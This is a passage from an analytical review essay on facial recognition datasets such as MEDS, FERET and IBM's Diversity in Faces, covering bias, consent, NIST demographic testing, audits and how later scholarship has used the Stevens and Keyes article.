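S is the number of categories, and each p is the share of faces in one of them. E is 1 when every category has the same share. If 90 per cent of the faces are lighter and 10 per cent darker, E is about 0.47. It is the same if the shares are reversed, because the formula does not depend on which group has which share. A better version of the complaint in endnote 14 would be that IBM defined diversity as a statistical spread without explaining which differences mattered or why.

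The scores also depend on how each measurement is divided into ranges, since a measurement like nose width has no natural categories. If the ranges are chosen so that each contains the same number of faces, E is 1 whoever is in the dataset. All 28 facial proportions scored between 0.992 and 0.995, which suggests that the scores largely reflect the choice of ranges. Merler and colleagues took the high scores as a sign that facial proportions contain information that age and gender miss. That may be true, but the scores are poor evidence for it.

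Heynen argues more broadly that the dataset is circular, because IBM labelled faces with categories of race and gender chosen in advance, and software would then learn to find those categories in new faces. This is convincing for gender. Merler and colleagues themselves wrote that their age model, which they also used for gender, was "not likely to be fair", so a dataset meant to reduce bias took some of its labels from a model they expected to be biased. The argument is less convincing for race, which IBM did not label, or for the width of a nose, which doesn't depend on how a person is categorised. Heynen does have a point about Merler and colleagues' remark that facial proportions help to predict race. The remark treats race as something that can be read off the face, which reminds him of nineteenth-century physiognomy. Still, he thinks the dataset may be "strongly preferable" to one made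 of celebrities.

In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) object to how IBM got the pictures. Neither the Flickr users who uploaded them nor the people in them had agreed to their use in a facial recognition dataset. A Creative Commons licence covers the photographer's copyright, and the person photographed may not know about it.

In 2020 Illinois residents sued IBM under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires companies to get written consent before collecting a scan of someone's face geometry. They also sued other companies that had obtained the dataset, including Microsoft and Amazon. That June IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Congress that the company no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition software, citing concerns that included mass surveillance and racial profiling. According to Raji and colleagues, IBM had already removed facial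 recognition from its public programming service in September 2019. The timing alone does not show that the dispute over Flickr caused either decision.

### Why equal error rates may not be enough

If the Slate figure is right, Black people were already heavily over-represented in MEDS, and adding more of their faces would not have made it fairer to them. But a company's training set can have too few Black faces even when a police archive has many, and more varied training photographs could reduce the errors without changing who is in the archive. The digital rights group EFF (2020) argues that the two problems compound each other, because software that misidentifies Black people more often is used to search databases that contain a disproportionate number of them.

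An invented example shows how much the effects of facial recognition depend on how it is used. Groups A and B each have 100,000 people. In a year, the police run 5,000 searches with pictures of people from group A and 1,000 with pictures of people from group B. The software wrongly matches 2 per cent of searches for both groups, and each false match identifies someone from the same group as the person pictured.

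Group A: 5,000 × 0.02 = 100 false matches, or 1 per 1,000 people

Group B: 1,000 × 0.02 = 20 false matches, or 0.2 per 1,000 people

The error rates are equal, but people in group A are five times as likely to be falsely matched. Making the software twice as accurate for everyone would halve both groups' risk but leave the ratio at five to one. Accuracy alone would equalise the risk only if group A's error rate were a fifth of group B's.

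De-biasing would still be worth doing. If the software had begun with error rates of 4 per cent for group A and 2 per cent for group B, group A would have had 200 false matches. Equalising the rates at 2 per cent would prevent 100 of them and reduce the ratio of group A's false matches to group B's from 10:1 to 5:1.

Better accuracy also does not help people who object to correct matches. The ACLU of Florida argues that a perfectly accurate system would still let governments track people to a protest or a doctor's office. *Facing Identity* describes the work of Tawana Petty, a Detroit activist. She has tried to keep marginalised communities from being visible to police surveillance at all, so for her, better representation in the data could make things worse.

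Collecting more varied faces can itself cause harm. Raji and colleagues cite a start-up that made a deal with Zimbabwe's government for access to millions of citizens' faces, through sources such as street cameras and a national facial database. Such a deal could make a dataset more representative without the consent of anyone in it.

### What diverse test data revealed

The strongest evidence for inclusion comes from *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. According to *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021), they tested three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female, using 1,270 pictures of public officials from three African and three Nordic countries. About 46 per cent of the faces were darker-skinned, compared with 19 per cent in Labeled Faces in the Wild. All three did worst on darker-skinned women. Error rates ranged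 from under 1 per cent for lighter-skinned men to as much as 35 per cent for darker-skinned women. A single overall score, like FERET's, could have hidden this gap.

Classifying gender is a different task from recognising a person. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* quotes NIST's complaint that people had wrongly used studies of gender classification to criticise recognition software. But NIST then tested recognition itself, and Patrick Grother, who wrote its report, said in a statement quoted by Privacy SOS that most of the algorithms had "demographic differentials". The think tank ITIF, in *The Critics Were Wrong*, replies that anyone can submit an algorithm to NIST, so bias in many of the nearly 200 it tested does not show that the best ones are biased. This is a fair point, but it is reassuring only if the police buy the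 best algorithms.

NIST's finding is also a problem for the Slate article. NIST could measure these differences because it had millions of labelled government photographs, including the mugshots and visa pictures that Stevens, Keyes and Wernimont objected to. A consent rule strict enough to exclude those pictures would have made the differences harder to find. Photographs of paid volunteers could replace some of the data, but recruiting millions of people would be expensive.

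Raji and colleagues offer evidence that public testing works, within limits. In 2019 they tested three companies' software on pictures of 80 celebrities, divided equally among darker-skinned and lighter-skinned men and women. Earlier audits had criticised Microsoft and Amazon for their gender classification, where the gap between their best and worst groups was now at most half a percentage point. Clarifai, which had not faced such an audit, had a gap of 19 points. But in estimating age, Microsoft and Amazon both had gaps of about 29 points. The companies seem to have fixed what the auditors had tested and done much less about other tasks. The age result is weaker evidence, because the groups also differed in average age.

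Buolamwini and Gebru both co-wrote *Saving Face*, which argues that a good audit result is not enough to justify using a system, though a bad one can be a reason to stop. That argument and Buolamwini's earlier pledge to prevent lethal uses suggest that the advocates of inclusion wanted more than better software. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) records that other researchers used Diversity in Faces in fairness research, so IBM's collection partly served its stated purpose despite the consent problem.

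### Which disagreements evidence can settle

Some of this dispute is about facts. Anyone with the MEDS metadata can count the dataset's Black subjects and photographs. To test whether balanced training data narrows the gaps, researchers can train the same software on different mixtures of faces and score each version on the same test set. They can also repeat an audit years later to see whether companies have improved on tasks that nobody had publicised.

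Other questions depend on values, such as whether a dead person's mugshot is fair material for research, or whether a city should accept routine face searches in return for solving more crimes. People who agree on every measurement, including error rates, could still disagree about both.

The argument from unequal searching is partly factual, and it needs police records of how many searches officers run on each group. If those records showed that officers run the same number of searches per person in each group, equal error rates would bring the groups' risks much closer together, and the case against relying on de-biasing would rest mainly on consent and surveillance.

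## How scholars have used and challenged the article since 2021

### Who cites the article

Scholars have rarely criticized or used *Seeing infrastructure* in detail. The clearest citation is in Taylor's 2024 chapter, which defines facial recognition by borrowing the article's line about it being an umbrella term, but does not discuss the article's argument about de-biasing. The Social Science Research Council also lists Stevens and Keyes's article in its online research library, which helps people find it but doesn't show what they thought of it. Most readers would have to pay for the full text, which has probably limited its use.

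Several later works discuss similar history, but the similarities are not evidence that the article influenced them. Lehmuskallio and Meyer (2022), in *Experimental Indices*, describe the history of facial recognition since the late 1960s as a series of "situational assemblages", using a term that was common in the humanities long before 2021. The Brazilian computer scientist da Hora (2026), in *Frankenstein in the Pipeline*, traces the technology back to nineteenth-century police archives. Da Hora, like Stevens and Keyes, cites Allan Sekula's history of police photography, and this shared source is enough to explain the resemblance.

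### Four datasets compared with 133

Other researchers were studying the history of datasets at the same time. In *Bringing the People Back In*, Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2020) proposed a "genealogy" of machine learning data. They thought researchers had paid much more attention to what datasets contained, and to their skew towards white, Western and male subjects, than to who had made them and why. They also described benchmarks as infrastructure. In 2021, some of the group published a critical history of ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled web photographs.

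Raji and Fried (2021), in *About Face*, went for breadth instead. They surveyed 133 face datasets made between 1976 and 2019, with 145 million images of nearly 18 million people. They gave these figures for each period:

| Period | Datasets | Average images | Average people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1996 | 5 | 2,032 | 136 |
| 1996–2007 | 37 | 11,250 | 1,641 |
| 2007–2014 | 33 | 46,308 | 4,078 |
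| After 2014 | 45 | 2,620,489 | 75,726 |

In the early periods, researchers usually had to hire photographers and recruit sitters. This was expensive, but it gave them a chance to ask permission, and they often mentioned consent in their papers. Labeled Faces in the Wild, released in 2007, was the first face dataset gathered from the web, and many teams copied the approach. Web photographs were cheaper and more varied, but nobody could realistically ask everyone in them for consent. After 2014, developers wanted such pictures in bulk to train deep neural networks.

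This account of cost and scale fits IBM's use of Flickr well. It fits MEDS less well, since the FBI already had the photographs and the dataset is small. MEDS and Diversity in Faces lacked consent for different reasons, though someone who read only the four cases might see one steady decline from FERET's signed forms to no consent at all.

A survey of this size is less reliable on individual datasets. Raji and Fried say the largest dataset from before 1996 had 14,126 images, which is the size of the finished FERET collection. That dataset alone would bring the average for the five datasets from that period to at least 2,825, so the 2,032 in the table can't be right. Elsewhere they count FERET in the second period. They also write that Bledsoe had a book of mugshots, a phrase his colleagues used only as a comparison. Datasets grew far too much for these errors to affect the main finding.

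*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, which covers more than 200 datasets, contains a similar error. It lists Diversity in Faces among the collections with race labels, although IBM recorded skin colour, not race. It also shows why people should read a dataset's documentation closely. Researchers had repeatedly used the German Credit dataset to test whether software treated men and women equally, although existing documentation showed that nobody could reliably recover a person's sex from the data.

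Surveys are better than case studies at showing how common a problem is. Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues reviewed image databases in 2020 and found that their makers presented race and gender labels as "insignificant, indisputable, and apolitical". In an endnote, Stevens and Keyes ask who assigns such labels, but they could not have shown from four datasets that the whole field neglects the question.

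### Is the history too American?

Taylor objects to the standard account, in which facial recognition begins in California in 1964, and in particular to an exhibition that Trevor Paglen built around Bledsoe's standard head. Taylor does not direct the objection at Stevens and Keyes, but it could also be made against them because all four of the datasets they study are American. Besides French mugshots and Mahalanobis's statistics, Taylor points to Chinese camera makers, facial recognition for farm animals, and India's Aadhaar identity system, which compares each applicant with the records of 1.3 billion people.

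The commercial evidence is the most convincing. One round of NIST's search test, reported in 2018, covered 203 algorithms from more than fifty companies, in countries including Japan, France, Israel, China, Russia and Lithuania. A history confined to the United States leaves out many of the people who build the software. But the same test also supports Stevens and Keyes's argument, because all of these companies sent their algorithms to an American agency, which scored them mainly on 26.6 million portraits that the companies never saw.

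Taylor's discussion of farm animals is less convincing. Taylor shows that agricultural firms use similar cameras and open-source software, but gives little evidence that work on cattle has affected systems for people.

Taylor also strengthens the American story by reporting that Bledsoe proposed that the Defense Department's research agency pay his company to study whether facial features could reveal a person's racial background. Sorting by race was therefore a research aim for him, as well as a way to reduce computation. Taylor compares this with China's use of facial recognition to pick out Uyghurs, and sees the same politics "recurring". The aims are similar, but Taylor offers no evidence that one project led to the other.

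Stevens and Keyes never claimed that facial recognition had a single origin, and an assemblage by definition has no centre. But their American focus limits what they can conclude, especially about race, because the race labels in MEDS are American categories and a government in India or Brazil would sort people differently.

### The training sets that are missing

A more serious problem, which nobody seems to have raised in print, is that none of the four cases is a large training set scraped from the web, the kind that modern recognition software learns from. Diversity in Faces came from the web, but IBM's labels describe faces without identifying the people, so software could not learn from them to match faces. By contrast, in 2014 Facebook researchers trained a system called DeepFace on four million profile pictures of more than 4,000 people. It scored 97.35 per cent on Labeled Faces in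 the Wild, with 27 per cent fewer errors than the previous best system.

Including such a dataset would have changed the article's account, because Facebook had these pictures from people using its website, not from the police or the army. Racial skew can also have a different cause in web collections. Raji and Fried say that such collections drifted towards the faces that Western media show most, so they tend to have too few darker-skinned people, whereas an archive of arrests may have too many. Stevens and Keyes's cases are much more informative about government archives than about celebrity photographs.

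In Stevens and Keyes's defence, FERET was the most cited dataset in Raji and Fried's survey, with 8,126 citations, compared with 3,746 for Labeled Faces in the Wild and 2,547 for VGGFace, a web collection from 2015. But older datasets have had longer to collect citations. Up to 2020, FERET averaged about 340 a year and VGGFace about 510. FERET clearly belongs in a history of the field, but it is a poor guide to the data used to train recent systems.

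### Whether origins still matter

No system on sale today was trained on Bledsoe's photographs, so it is fair to ask what we can learn about current software from their history. Raji and Fried think the history matters a great deal. They write that police and military aims shaped everything from the choice of data to how researchers measure success, and they describe the field's legacy as that of "a military and carceral technology". But in their own survey, the most cited dataset from before 1996 was a 1976 collection of emotional expressions, and they say that emotion datasets often came from psychology. Their claim is stronger for facial recognition alone, because Bledsoe probably worked for the CIA and the Army ran FERET.

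An origin matters if something from it is still in use, and researchers can check this case by case. By this standard, FERET's ranked list of candidates matters because NIST's search tests still use one, while Bledsoe's standard head does not because later methods dropped it. Ciston (2025), in *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets*, adds that traces of a training set stay in a model however people later use the model. This is a good reason to study the data that a current model learned from, and it makes the missing web collections a bigger gap.

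Da Hora avoids the problem by locating the harm in the method itself, which current systems share. In da Hora's example, software reduces a surveillance picture of about two million pixel values to a straightened, cropped face of 12,544 pixels, then to a list of 512 numbers. (Da Hora gives the reduction from the straightened face to the list as about 4,000 to one, but that is the ratio for the whole picture; the ratio for the cropped face is about 25 to one.) Institutions then trust the numbers over other ways of knowing who someone is. Da Hora argues that better data cannot fix this and that governments should stop using such lists to decide people's rights.

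If da Hora is right, the history of datasets matters less than Stevens and Keyes think, because a system trained entirely on willing and varied volunteers would do the same harm. But two systems that use this method can have very different error rates, and that difference matters to someone facing a wrongful arrest. Da Hora also accepts that people still recognise each other in ordinary ways, and that the harm lies in the authority institutions give to the score. A law could reduce that authority without changing the method, for example by forbidding arrests based on a match alone.

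### What happened to the mugshots

Events since 2021 have made MEDS look like a well-chosen case. In March 2023 Keegan, in *Special Database 18*, an article for the news site The Markup, described an older NIST collection of 3,248 mugshots of 1,573 people. The FBI had shared it with NIST in the 1990s and confirmed that everyone in it was dead. So MEDS was not a one-off, and the FBI had been supplying pictures of dead arrestees for at least a decade before it. (This is the collection that Taylor may have confused with Bledsoe's photographs.)

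Keegan sorted the records by age and found 175 people who were minors when the police photographed them, including two 12-year-olds. Anyone with the dataset could have done the same. After Keegan asked about this, NIST paused distribution to remove the minors' pictures and told earlier recipients to delete them. A spokesperson said that, to the best of NIST's knowledge, nobody had ever notified the families of the people in the collection.

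One research team used the collection in a study that tried to infer "criminal tendency" from faces. The publisher later retracted the study because the team had not sought ethics approval before working with the mugshots. A broader and more obvious objection is that a mugshot shows whom the police arrested, not who committed a crime.

NIST still offers its *Multiple Encounter Dataset (MEDS-II)* (2011) on request. In August 2026, the US Commerce Department's public data catalogue also listed it, with a description that had not changed since 2011 and a download link that may no longer work.

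Tucker (2024) extends the discussion of mugshots from recognition software to image generators. *Interoperable and Standardized Algorithmic Images* argues that when a user asks for "a mugshot", these generators reproduce the biases of mugshot databases. Tucker wants developers to stop reusing such data uncritically, and thinks that blocking the request would not address the underlying problem. The explanation is plausible, but the generators were trained on pictures from across the web, including some from news stories about arrests, so biased output does not show that they were trained on MEDS or any other government dataset.

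### What a test score predicts

NIST's 2019 study of demographic differences is still important evidence on de-biasing. Privacy SOS explains how NIST compared algorithms that score matches on different scales. NIST set each algorithm's threshold so that it wrongly matched white men at a fixed rate, such as one in 10,000, and then measured other groups at the same threshold. If the rate for another group was 20 in 10,000, the software was 20 times as likely to confuse two members of that group as two white men. Most of the algorithms did worse on Black, Asian and Native American faces. These results describe the software of 2019, and a buyer today would need newer results.

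Even a good recent score leaves open how software will perform in use, and people on each side of this argument often quote different kinds of number. Raji and Fried mention NIST's announcement of a 0.2 per cent failure rate, and also a report that 81 per cent of the suspects flagged by the London police's system were the wrong people. Both figures could be right. Suppose, with invented figures, that a camera scans 100,000 passers-by, of whom 20 are on a watchlist. The system finds 18 of the 20 and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everyone else:

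False alerts: 99,980 × 0.001 ≈ 100

Share of alerts that are wrong: 100 ÷ (100 + 18) ≈ 85 per cent

The software correctly clears about 99.9 per cent of the innocent people it scans, but most of its alerts are wrong because so few passers-by are on the list.

The threshold also matters. According to Raji and Fried, when Amazon was criticized for its software's performance on some demographic groups, it retested the software at a higher threshold, while its police customers were using the much lower default. The Federation of American Scientists also warns that errors seem to increase more for some groups than for others in uncontrolled conditions. A gap that looks small in a NIST test could therefore be larger in real-world use.

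Field trials can be hard to interpret too. In *Facial recognition technology keeps making the same mistakes*, the civil liberties network INCLO describes a trial in which UK Border Force scanned thousands of passengers on the Dublin–Holyhead ferry route against a watchlist of 6,535 people and found no matches. INCLO questions whether the trial was effective or proportionate. The software may have missed people on the list, or none of them may have taken the ferry. Even 2,000 passengers would mean about 13 million comparisons without a false match, so the threshold was probably strict, which makes missed matches more likely.

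The dispute now extends to US immigration enforcement. Tech Policy Press has published an attack on immigration agency ICE's "reckless reliance" on facial recognition. Criminal Legal News' *Federal Facial Recognition Technology Fails Again* reports that the US Commission on Civil Rights wants law enforcement systems tested for privacy safeguards and equitable use as well as accuracy. It also mentions complaints in 2023 that Black asylum seekers had trouble booking appointments because facial recognition failed on them. NIST's tests use stored photographs, so they could miss such a problem if the software fails while someone is still trying to take a picture.
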